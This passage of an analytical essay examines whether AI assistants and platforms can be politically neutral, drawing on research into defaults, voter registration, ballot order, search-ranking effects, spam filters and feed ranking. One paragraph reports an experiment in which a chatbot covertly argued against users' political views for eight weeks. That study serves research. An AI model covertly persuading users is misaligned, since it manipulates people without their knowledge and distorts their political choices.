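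The plan could also test for targeting directly. The auditors would set up pairs of new accounts with the same location, browser and settings, and choose at random which account in each pair reads liberal news and which reads conservative news. If the reminder appeared more often in the liberal accounts, the reading history would be the likely cause. This test would help assess Epstein's 2024 claim that Google was sending reminders to register to vote to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. A gap of that size is easier to explain without targeting than a perfect split is, because Democrats and Republicans differ in age and in where they live. Matched accounts would remove those differences.

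Even a perfect audit of delivery wouldn't resolve Epstein's complaint about the universal reminder, because it can't show whose supporters voted because of the reminder. To find that out, Google would have to run an experiment like Facebook's and compare the effect on turnout among registered Democrats and registered Republicans.

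## Defaults, and whether doing nothing is neutral

When Google put a vote reminder on its homepage, it decided what people would see if they did nothing. An AI company makes the same kind of decision when it releases an assistant with election reminders switched on or off. Research on defaults suggests that many users will keep the default setting. If so, the company largely decides how many people get the reminder, even if it leaves reminders off.

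### Why people keep the default

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Some countries count people as donors only if they sign up (opt-in), while others count everyone who hasn't objected (opt-out). In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two groups in Europe and found that the share of registered donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher in the opt-out countries, according to *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021).

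Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an experiment, which *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes. When the default was to donate, 82 percent of participants chose to be donors, compared with 42 percent when the default was not to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79 percent chose to donate. The article also cites a study of new employees in which 86 percent joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default and 50 percent when it was not.

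A default can change how many people sign up for something much more than it changes what happens afterwards. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out rules raised actual organ donations by only about 16 percent. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that opt-out rules are one factor among many, and that hospitals also need the means to collect and transplant organs.

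*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, the opt-out default raised the share of people who ended up with the option by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

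Psychologists offer three explanations for why defaults work. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

To compare these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each one would apply to each study, given its design. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. The effort needed to reject the default made no detectable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then required a notarised statement.

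### The dispute over average effects

Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare studies with different outcomes. The average effect was 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43, and the average for defaults was 0.62. They estimated that about 15 percent of nudges would backfire.

These averages are probably too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) adjusted for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the overall average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

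The correction matters more for reminders than for defaults. Maier and colleagues analysed three types of nudge separately. The type that includes reminders had a corrected average effect of 0.01, with moderately strong evidence that the true average is zero. The type that includes defaults had a corrected average effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data were inconclusive about whether the true average was above zero. Szaszi and colleagues warn against expecting large and consistent effects, but name defaults as an exception.

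An average near zero also doesn't mean that every nudge fails. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the effects in the data were positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The same data could arise if most nudges did almost nothing and a few worked well. This is a fair objection to the claim that nudges don't work, but it is less help to a company with a new nudge, which doesn't know in advance whether that nudge is one of the few that work well.

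DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided the publication problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the records of every trial that two American government "nudge units" had run. In 126 trials on more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of journal articles. The typical treatment group had about 10,000 people in the government trials and about 500 in the journal articles. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the small samples in the journal articles.

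DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, so their 1.4-point estimate covers letters, simplified forms, reminders and similar messages. The figure is relevant to a reminder such as "Election day is Tuesday" but not to the decision to switch that reminder on for everyone.

A newer synthesis leaves some doubt about how much stronger defaults are than other nudges. It covers 14 meta-analyses and about 30 million people, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*. Nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults, had an average effect of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for nudges that provide information, but the difference could be due to chance. The overall average of 0.27 fell to almost zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Individual default studies are still more convincing than reminder studies, because gaps of 30 or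 40 points are hard to explain by selective publication alone.

### Registration as a default

Most American states require people to register before they can vote, so someone who does nothing can't vote. In 1993 Congress required states to offer registration at motor-vehicle offices and other government agencies. Most of the law's supporters came from one party, and opponents accused them of seeking an advantage. Grimmer and Hersh cite a 1998 study by Knack and White that found that the law had essentially no partisan effect.

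The 1993 law made registration easier, but people still had to say yes. Under automatic registration, the state registers any eligible person who visits the motor-vehicle office and doesn't decline. Twenty states and the District of Columbia had authorised this by early 2023. In California, people can decline during the visit, while Oregon registers them first and then sends a postcard they can use to opt out.

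It is hard to tell how many of these people would have registered and voted anyway. In *Happy birthday*, Seljan and Gronke (2023) estimated this by comparing people whose birthdays fall just before the registration deadline with those whose birthdays fall just after it. Driving licences in both states expire on the holder's birthday, so the first group is more likely to be registered in time, but the two groups should otherwise be equally interested in the election. Seljan and Gronke found that automatic registration raised turnout, particularly under systems like Oregon's, where doing nothing leaves a person registered.

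Automatic voter registration increases turnout less than it increases registration. *The Registration and Turnout Effects of Automatic Voter Registration* (McGhee, Hill and Romero, 2021) found that the policy raises registration substantially, but that the people it adds are less likely to vote than other registered voters. Seljan and Gronke cite an earlier, rougher estimate that about 40,000 people, or 1.9 percent of Oregon's voters, voted in 2016 because of automatic registration.

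The clearest evidence on party comes from registered voters who had moved house. Kim (2022), in *Automatic Voter Reregistration as a Housewarming Gift*, studied Orange County, California, where officials used postal records to update voters' addresses and sent each voter a postcard about the change. The law bars such updates in the 90 days before an election, so the final update before the 2018 election covered people who had moved in the first half of June but not the second.

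Kim compared 3,294 voters whose addresses the officials had updated with 2,291 others who had moved in the same month. Turnout was 64.0 percent in the first group and 58.1 percent in the second. After adjusting for other differences, Kim estimates the effect at 5.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 8.2. The postcard may have served as a reminder, but it can't explain the whole effect, because people who had moved within the same precinct also received it and their turnout did not detectably rise.

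The effect differed by party. Turnout rose by 8.1 points among Republicans and 7.4 points among people registered with a smaller party or none, while the rise among Democrats was too small to distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that a larger share of Democrats were already signed up to vote by post, and the update made less difference to postal voters. Kim doubts that this explains the whole gap.

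### Why large changes shift few votes

Grimmer and Hersh use the Orange County case to show that a large effect on turnout can barely change the result. About 100,000 registered voters moved within the county between the 2016 and 2018 elections. A 6-point rise in their turnout would add 6,000 votes, and about 52 percent of the movers were Republican, so Republicans would gain a net of about 240 votes. They calculate that this would raise the Republican share of the vote by 0.006 percentage points.

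That calculation assumes that Republican and Democratic movers respond equally, but Kim's results suggest that those in the sample didn't. About a third of them belonged to each party. If all 100,000 movers were like them, a rise of 8.1 points among Republicans would add about 2,650 Republican votes. A rise of 1.9 points among Democrats, the middle of Kim's range, would add about 630 Democratic votes. The net Republican gain would then be about 2,000 votes, more than eight times the gain under Grimmer and Hersh's assumption.

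Even this larger figure is only about 0.2 percent of the roughly one million votes cast. It is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap between the parties as large as Kim's about one time in twenty, and the calculation leaves out about 2,600 extra votes from people outside the two main parties, who may lean Democratic.

Under universal postal voting, officials send every registered voter a ballot. This can change the voting routine of most of the electorate, but Grimmer and Hersh report that Thompson and colleagues, and separately Barber and Holbein, estimated in 2020 that it raises turnout by only about 2 percentage points. Barber and Holbein place its effect between that of one nonpartisan phone call and that of one letter that puts social pressure on people to vote. Grimmer and Hersh add that researchers usually can't distinguish the partisan effects of voting reforms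 from zero.

In a hypothetical state with a million eligible people, automatic registration adds 100,000 of them to the rolls. If 30 percent of these new registrants vote and they split 53 to 47, the policy adds 30,000 votes and gives one party a net gain of 1,800. Postal voting might lead 600,000 people to vote by mail but add only 20,000 votes, because the rest would have voted anyway. With the same split, the net gain is 1,200.

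Both effects are small for policies that cause so much political argument, but several times larger than the 400 votes from the earlier 60–40 reminder. Registration removes an obstacle for people who might otherwise be unable to vote, while a reminder only gives them information.

### The defaults an assistant sets

At least four of an assistant's defaults could affect an election: whether it mentions the election before the user does, which sources it draws on, which language it uses, and whether its reminders are on. Their effects on turnout are conjecture, because no published experiment appears to have randomly varied any of them and then checked who voted.

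The effect of the reminder setting is the easiest to estimate. In the region of a million people, suppose half use the assistant. If switching from opt-in to opt-out raised the share of users with reminders on by 27 points, the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, 135,000 more people would get the reminder. The switch wouldn't make the reminder any better at getting people to vote, so at a response of 0.4 points it would add 540 votes. If those votes split 60–40, the net effect would be 108 votes.

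Whether the system raises the election unasked could matter more. On the earlier figures, a notice that appears only when people ask how to vote reaches 3.2 percent of the electorate and adds 128 votes. Showing the same notice to every user adds 2,000, about 16 times as many.

A uniform default can also reach the two sides unequally. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to keep a default if they distrust whoever set it. Suppose the assistant has 250,000 users on each side and reminders start switched on, but party B's supporters trust the company less, so 20 percent of them switch the reminders off, compared with 10 percent of party A's. The reminder then adds 900 votes for A and 800 for B, a net gain of 100 votes for A, even though the company has treated everyone alike.

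Language could have a similar effect. If a notice appears in English until the user changes a setting, people who mainly read Spanish may overlook it. The choice of sources is harder to assess, because it affects what people learn about candidates as well as whether they vote. Users may also take the sources an assistant consults first as a recommendation. The closest measurement comes from the Princeton experiment with ChatGPT's memory, in which turning on one setting moved answers slightly towards the user's own party.

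A company that turns reminders on by default can at least be open about it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which telling people about a nudge did not change how strongly it affected them. The effect depended on whether people already wanted the option the nudge favoured.

### Whether an assistant can avoid choosing

The usual support for premise 5, that silence isn't neutral either, is Thaler and Sunstein's argument that anyone who designs a choice has to present it in some way. An assistant's reminder setting has to start either on or off, and some users who never touch it would have ended up with the other option if it had started the other way. So the company affects who gets a reminder whichever default it picks, even if nobody thought about the choice. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* says that designers settle the features of a default "consciously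 or unconsciously".

Whether the company turns election reminders on or off by default, it influences who gets one. It might still avoid helping a party, because either setting might leave the margin almost unchanged. Instead of picking a default, a company could ask every new user whether they want election reminders. It would still have to choose when to ask and how to word the question, and the question itself might remind people of the election. But each person's answer would determine whether they got a reminder.

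Thaler and Sunstein's argument is weaker when voting never comes up. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet the day before an election isn't choosing whether to vote in that conversation, just as a customer buying nails in a hardware shop isn't. An assistant can answer millions of such requests without presenting the election at all, so it is hard to call its silence a nudge.

Silence is harder to defend when the user asks a question whose answer would normally include the election. Suppose a user asks what is happening in town on Tuesday, and the assistant lists a concert and a road closure but not the vote. The user might reasonably conclude that nothing else important is happening. The assistant has to choose what to mention, and leaving out the election is part of that choice.

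Even if silence affects the result, it may be less objectionable than sending a reminder. Many people think it is worse to cause an outcome than to allow it. If a reminder would give party B 400 extra votes, a company that sends it changes the margin, while a company that stays silent leaves the margin where voters and campaigns put it, as do the supermarkets and phone companies that send nothing.

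But an omission can be partisan too. Suppose a company schedules a reminder, learns from a test that the reminder would help party B, and cancels it for that reason. The company has used its control of the assistant to help party A, even though it sent nothing. To judge whether the omission was partisan, an observer would have to know why the company didn't send a reminder.

Research on defaults also gives a reason to doubt that silence is neutral. People tend to treat the status quo as the reference point, so keeping it feels like doing nothing. If a company drops a reminder that people are used to, such as Facebook's voting button, the removal can look like the partisan act even though the company is now silent.

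### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose the region has 500,000 supporters of each party. With no reminder from anyone, 310,000 of A's supporters and 290,000 of B's vote, so A wins by 20,000. A reminder from the assistant would bring out another 800 people for A and 1,200 for B, cutting A's lead to 19,600. The table compares each decision with six possible baselines and shows which party gains.

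| Baseline | If the company sends the reminder | If the company stays silent |
|---|---:|---:|
| The assistant doesn't exist, and its users see no other reminder | B gains 400 | No change |
| The assistant doesn't exist, and its users see an equally effective reminder elsewhere | No change | A gains 400 |
| The assistant as it was at the last election, with a reminder | No change | A gains 400 |
| The assistant as it was at the last election, without a reminder | B gains 400 | No change |
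| The company asks all users, and three quarters on each side accept the reminder | B gains 100 | A gains 300 |
| Every eligible person votes | A gains 19,600 | A gains 20,000 |

The second row matters because an assistant that never mentions elections could still lower the number of people who see a reminder, if enough people use it instead of Google and so miss the reminder on Google's homepage. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

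In every row, the two decisions differ by 400 votes. An experiment can measure that difference, but identifying the neutral decision requires arguing for a baseline.

Premise 5 is therefore true under some baselines and false under others. Silence is neutral in the first and fourth rows, and sending the reminder is neutral in the second and third. In the fifth row neither is neutral, but the company could match the baseline by asking its users. Only the last row supports the conclusion that the company has no neutral choice. Almost all of the gap in that row comes from a turnout difference that existed before the assistant did anything, so it is odd to hold the company responsible for the gap.

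A baseline without the assistant best suits a new product, because the company can ask what introducing the assistant changes. The comparison gets harder as people come to rely on the assistant, because nobody knows how they would otherwise have learned about the election. Comparing the assistant with its own past behaviour is easier, and it protects campaigns that have planned around a familiar reminder. But this treats whatever the company did first as neutral. A company could introduce a reminder in a quiet local election, when few people would object, and defend it as normal practice at the next presidential one. It could also switch baselines between elections to justify its decision, unless it had to name the baseline before deciding whether to send the reminder.

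## Rankings: the same order for everyone

A company can decide not to send an election reminder, but an assistant that lists the candidates for mayor has to name one of them first. People usually read a list from the top, and many stop before the end. In a 2015 paper that Epstein attached to his Senate testimony, he and Ronald Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which the first result got 32.5 percent and the second got 17.6 percent. If everyone sees the same order, the same item gets that extra attention every time.

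### Candidates at the top of the ballot

California's election ballots offer the best evidence on the effect of being listed first, because the state decides the order of candidates by lot. Since 1975, state law has required officials to draw the letters of the alphabet at random. Candidates for statewide office appear in that order in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts. In each later district, the name at the top moves to the bottom and the others move up one place.

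Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates. The estimates were a gain of 0.05 percentage points for Democrats and a loss of 0.06 for Republicans, each with a margin of error of about a point. In primaries, Democrats gained 1.9 points from being listed first and Republicans gained 2.2. In general elections for superintendent of education, a nonpartisan office, candidates listed first gained about 4 points.

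Ho and Imai's explanation is that learning about each candidate takes effort, so some voters settle on an acceptable name before reaching the end of the list. In a general election, the party label gives most voters a reason to keep looking for their own side's candidate, but they don't have that reason in a primary, where all the candidates have the same label.

Krosnick, Miller and Tichy (2003) reported a much larger effect in California in 2000, where George W. Bush did 9.5 points better in areas that listed him first than in areas that listed him last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in Republican registration, which ballot order could not have affected because the state measured it before the election. A single lottery sets the rotation for every district, and Bush happened to be listed first in areas that were more Republican. When Ho and Imai compared first position with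 all other positions instead of only the last, his gain fell to about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The Center for Civic Design (2025) still includes the 10-point advantage in its guidance on ballot order.

First place on the ballot matters more in local elections. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, examined 7,846 California races for city councils, school boards and community colleges, none of which show party labels. Candidates listed first won 55.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if order made no difference. Being listed first won them about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost. Order hurt candidates in the middle of the list the most. Winners who had been listed first were also more likely to lose the next election, which suggests that some were weaker candidates.

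### Lotteries, rotation and shuffling

The local races in Meredith and Salant's data use the lottery without the rotation, so every voter in a city sees the same order. Each candidate has a fair chance of getting the top place, but whoever gets it keeps it across the whole city.

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a race between two candidates, where 2,000 choose whoever is listed first and the rest split evenly. If everyone sees the same order, the candidate at the top wins by 2,000 votes, whether officials chose the order by lottery or by favouritism. If the order alternates between districts with similar voters, each candidate gets 1,000 of the 2,000 first-listed votes and the race is tied. If each voter sees a separately shuffled order, chance typically leaves one candidate ahead by around 45 votes.

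Printing a different ballot for each voter would be difficult, but an assistant could easily shuffle the names each time someone asks. This would avoid the problem with Bush's numbers in California, where rotation by district happened to correlate with party strength.

Shuffling can remove the tilt from a list because each candidate can take every place in turn, but a turnout reminder such as "Election day is Tuesday" has no places to swap. Any tilt comes from who reads it and who acts on it. If a company showed the reminder in the earlier 60–40 example to a random half of its users, the net effect would fall from 400 votes to 200, but the same party would still gain. To remove the tilt, the company could show the reminder to all of party B's supporters who use the assistant and only two thirds of party A's. It would then have to find out or guess its users' politics and treat them differently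 on that basis.

Shuffling a list gives both candidates the same chance of being listed first, but it doesn't make the two parties' supporters equally easy to sway. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users on each side, and 5 percent of A's supporters switch when they see B listed first, while 3 percent of B's switch when they see A first. A random order would show the other side's candidate first to about half of each group, so about 2,500 people would switch from A to B and 1,500 from B to A. The order would favour neither candidate, but B would end up with about 1,000 more supporters than if the assistant had shown no list.

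### Search results in the laboratory

A ballot lists only names, while a search engine also affects what people read about the candidates. Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results can change how people say they would vote. They built a mock search engine with 30 real results about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They chose a foreign election so that their American participants would be undecided.

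Participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes and then answered again. All could open the same 30 pages. One group saw pro-Gillard pages first, another saw pro-Abbott pages first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Epstein and Robertson later ran a similar experiment in India during the 2014 national election, with undecided voters who had not yet voted.

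The main measure is the percentage increase in the number of people who support the favoured candidate. In the national American sample, 701 of the 1,400 people who saw a slanted order preferred that candidate before searching, and 961 did afterwards. The number of supporters therefore rose by 37.1 percent, while their share of the whole group rose by 18.6 percentage points. The table gives both measures.

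| Experiment | Participants | Increase in supporters | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| San Diego, three experiments | 102 in each | 37–63% | 16–28 |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The effect was much smaller in India, where participants knew the candidates and a real campaign was under way. It also varied by party in the American online sample, where the slanted order increased the number of people supporting the favoured candidate by 54.4 percent among Republicans and 37.7 percent among Democrats.

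Slanted results are easy to disguise. In the first San Diego experiment, a quarter of those who saw a slanted order noticed it. In the third experiment, the researchers swapped the third result with one near the bottom that favoured the other candidate. Nobody appeared to notice the slant, and the candidate it favoured still gained 37 percent more supporters. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that they probably missed some people who noticed, because they asked participants only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them.

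Warnings reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and search results about the 2015 British election. Without a warning, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 percent. A banner saying that the results favoured one candidate reduced the increase to 22.1 percent, and labelling each result as well reduced it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating between the two candidates' results removed the effect. Alternation resembles rotating names on a ballot, except that someone first has to judge which candidate each page favours.

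The method also works on other subjects. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found increases of 18 to 31 percent in support for the favoured view on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, among people without strong opinions. A behavioural study in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) found that the slant of the order helped predict changes in opinion only when people clicked through to the articles, so a slanted list may have very little effect on people who read only the headlines.

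### From the laboratory to an election

To estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiply the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided and the increase in supporters. If 80 percent are online, 10 percent of those are undecided and support rises by 25 percent, the margin is 2 percent of the vote. The multiplication is sound for two candidates who start out tied among undecided voters. The result depends mostly on whether an increase measured minutes after a search would last until election day.

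The Indian result is a better guide than the American ones because it involved real voters. Under the same assumptions, 80,000 of a million voters would be online and undecided. A rise of 3.6 points would move about 2,900 of them. If they all came from the main rival, the margin would change by about 5,700 votes, compared with 400 for the 60–40 reminder. But for the effect to be that large, all 80,000 would have to look up the candidates, see a heavily slanted order and keep any new preference until they voted. They would also have to be as easy to sway as people whom researchers had asked to search.

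Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect might fade, but they expect repeated exposure to strengthen it, as advertising strengthens brands. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* makes the same claim about repeated exposure to similarly biased content online.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the closest test of long exposure in ordinary use. The study gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

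Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. The same objection applies to the mock search engine, whose users were told to read about the candidates. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in AI persuasion studies have not appeared in the real world.

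If an assistant always slanted the same way and moved just 1 percent of 300,000 voters from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 6,000 votes. The experiment doesn't directly support that figure, because it measured views on a policy, and many people who change their minds about a policy still vote for the same party.

### Spam filters in the 2020 campaign

The experiments used deliberately slanted results. Email filters are a better test of a rule that mentions no party, because they sort campaign mail by signals such as the sender's record and how people have treated similar messages.

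Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University (2022) created 102 email accounts and signed them up for messages from candidates in the 2020 American elections. Over five months, Gmail sent most Republican messages to spam and delivered most Democratic ones to the inbox, a gap of about 59 percentage points. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic messages to spam, by about 20 and 14 points.

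Google replied that its filters respond to users' actions and ignore political affiliation. It also criticised the study for relying on a few new accounts. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, objected to politicians who cited only the Gmail gap. He told *The Washington Post* that the pattern changed dramatically once the simulated users began marking which messages they wanted.

Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed the case in January 2023 after accepting that Google had commercial reasons for filtering spam. A federal judge in California dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit later that year and an amended version in 2024. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law.

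The senders' behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because if Republican campaigns had just sent more messages that looked like spam, all three services should have flagged Republican mail more often. The filters must have weighed the same mail differently, or learned from users with different habits. Even in a new account, filtering depends on other people's choices, because the filter learns from messages that earlier users marked as spam. If Gmail's users had reported Republican mail more often, a rule that treated every report alike would have produced a partisan gap. The study can't distinguish that from a flaw in the filter without Google's records.

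### Political posts on Twitter and X

Twitter, now X, could better isolate the effect of its ranking because it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed when it introduced a ranked one in 2016. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), most of them Twitter employees, compared the reach of the same politicians' posts in the two feeds. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left. In Canada, it increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 167 percent and Liberals' by 43 percent.

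Differences in how often the parties posted can't explain this, because both groups of users could see the same posts. The ranking made a difference, but it worked by predicting which posts people would respond to. Conservative politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, or their followers may have been more active, but Huszár and colleagues did not establish which.

In 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks and also measured their opinions. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

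The difference seems to come partly from the accounts users chose to follow. The ranked feed showed more conservative content, and people responded by following conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was turned off. The experiment found no detectable change in which party people identified with, so the ranking's effect on votes is unknown.

In these cases, the algorithm and its users can both contribute to the result. If one party's supporters engage more, a rule that rewards engagement favors that party's content, just as a reminder helps a party more if its supporters are more likely to respond. A company can change the rule even if it didn't cause the difference in engagement.

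### When an assistant gives one answer

Someone who searches for a candidate can scroll down to the tenth result. An assistant usually writes a single answer, which may name three of seven candidates and cite two or three sources. The other four candidates don't appear further down, where a user might still find them.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* compared search results that favoured one candidate with the same results under a box that gave a direct answer. People clicked on about a fifth fewer results when they saw the box. The number of supporters for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference that could be chance.

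*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied shopping instead of voting. When sponsored products were only displayed prominently, about 22 percent of people chose one in a search engine and about 27 percent in a chat, again a difference that could be chance. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored products, 61 percent chose one. Shoppers have less reason to resist than partisans do, but the result suggests that what an assistant writes about each candidate matters more than which one it names first. Shuffling the names would therefore probably help less than correcting a slanted description.

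The order is still worth randomizing, because doing so takes little work and is easy to check. An assistant's wording varies between conversations, but that doesn't give each candidate an equal chance of being listed first, and the same name might come first nine times in ten. The company could have ordinary software shuffle the official list of candidates before the assistant writes its answer. An auditor could then ask the same question from 400 accounts. With two candidates and a fair shuffle, each would come first between 180 and 220 times in about 95 percent of such tests.

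Sources and omissions are harder to audit. An audit that rates the slant of whole answers, as the Princeton test of ChatGPT did, can miss that a fair-sounding answer relies on one side's preferred newspapers. Incomplete answers, like many in the test of voting questions described earlier, can also affect people unequally. If an answer leaves out that a state allows registration on election day, it does no harm to someone already registered but may lead an unregistered person to give up on voting.

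### Whether a ranking can do without a point of view

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann raised a more basic objection in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), when critics of Google wanted the law to require neutral search results. He argued that people use a search engine because it favours some pages over others, and its designers need a view about what users want in order to decide which pages to favour. Every change to the ranking moves some websites up and others down, so a website's loss of traffic doesn't show that the search engine did anything wrong.

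This argument is persuasive for most of what an assistant does. When someone asks how to register to vote, the election office's page should come before a stranger's blog, and a random order would make the answer worse. But the company has to judge which sources are reliable. If one party's supporters rely more on sources the company judges unreliable, the ranking will have a partisan effect even if every judgement is correct.

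The objection is much weaker for a list of candidates. If a user asks "Who is running for mayor?", every name on the ballot is an equally good answer, so a random order is no worse for the user. If the user asks which candidates want to cut property taxes, the assistant should pick out the ones who do, and can then shuffle those. Randomisation works only among equally good answers, and someone has to decide which answers are equally good.

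Grimmelmann later suggested, in *Speech Engines* (2014), that a search engine is best seen as an adviser to its users. An adviser may have opinions about which sources are best, but it betrays the user if it recommends a page it believes is worse for its own benefit. By that standard, an assistant could put the same newspaper first for everyone if the company believed it was the most accurate, but not if the company's reason was that the newspaper supported its preferred candidate, even though users would see the same list either way.

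## Neutral in aim, in treatment or in effect

If a company puts the same newspaper first for every user in order to help a candidate, it treats its users alike but has a partisan aim. A company with no political purpose can send every user the same reminder and still add more votes for one party than for the other. Whether either company has been neutral depends on whether an observer judges it by aim, treatment or effect.

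A nudge is neutral in aim if the company did not adopt it to help a political side. It is neutral in treatment if the company treats people the same whatever their politics. It is neutral in effect if no side gains from it compared with a stated baseline.

Philosophers worked out these standards for governments, mostly while arguing over whether a state may favour one religion or way of life. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* (1993) that Fisher and colleagues quote, John Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean that a government does nothing in order to favour any particular "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's general view of what is good and right in life. This is neutrality of aim. To be neutral in effect, the state would also have to avoid making any doctrine more popular, or compensate if it did. Rawls thought this hopeless, since even a just constitution influences which ways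 of life attract followers.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz judged neutrality by its effects. On his account, someone is neutral between two sides only if they help or hinder both equally. He doubted that complete neutrality was possible in politics, but wrote that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent".

Will Kymlicka replied in a 1989 article, *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality*, that liberals such as Rawls had never promised equal consequences. They wanted neutral justification, which means that a government may not defend a policy by saying that one way of life is better than another. If people are free to join and leave religious groups, some groups will grow and others will die out, even though the government has ranked none of them. Similarly, a company can justify a reminder by saying that citizens should know when the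 election is, whichever party's supporters respond more. Justification is not quite the same as aim, because a company that secretly wants party A to win could give the same reason.

Alan Patten defended neutrality of treatment in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He considers a state neutral if its policies accommodate rival ways of life equally, for instance by offering two religions the same help on the same terms. If one religion then grows faster, that alone doesn't make the policy unfair. But good intentions are not enough either, since a government that funds only one religion by mistake has still treated the other worse. It is hard to say what counts as the same help. An English-only reminder, for instance, is the same for every user but is less accommodating to people who mainly read Spanish.

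### Whether a company owes what a state owes

Fisher and colleagues say that the principles behind these definitions also apply to private companies, but they don't argue the point at length. Some of the reasons for a neutral state are much weaker for a company. A government taxes everyone and can imprison people who disobey it, while someone who dislikes ChatGPT can use Gemini or neither. Companies also have political rights. The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations allows a corporation to endorse a candidate publicly. Fisher and colleagues add that the Constitution protects companies' speech, so a law requiring neutral assistants might fail in court even if neutrality is desirable.

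The freedom to switch products also protects people less than it seems to, because a person who stops using a partisan assistant still lives under the government that its remaining users help to elect. A newspaper's readers can see its endorsement and allow for it, but an assistant's users can't see the answers other people get. A company that tells the public its models are politically neutral, as OpenAI did before the 2026 midterms, also gives people a reason to rely on their neutrality.

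These points support requiring a dominant assistant to be neutral in aim and treatment, at least if it doesn't openly declare a side. They give weaker support for requiring neutral effects, because democratic governments don't meet that standard. Nearly all the election laws that Grimmer and Hersh studied favour one party by a few votes.

### What American law asks about voter drives

American campaign-finance law limits what companies may give to candidates and requires them to disclose some of their spending on federal elections. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts the cost of messages encouraging the public to vote if they don't urge people to support or oppose a candidate or party and the company doesn't coordinate them with a campaign.

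The conditions are stricter for a voter drive, which can include services such as rides to the polls. A company may not direct a get-out-the-vote drive primarily at people registered with the party it favours. It must offer help regardless of political preference and tell people so in writing. It may not pay workers according to how many supporters of a candidate they bring in. None of these conditions depends on which party gains votes.

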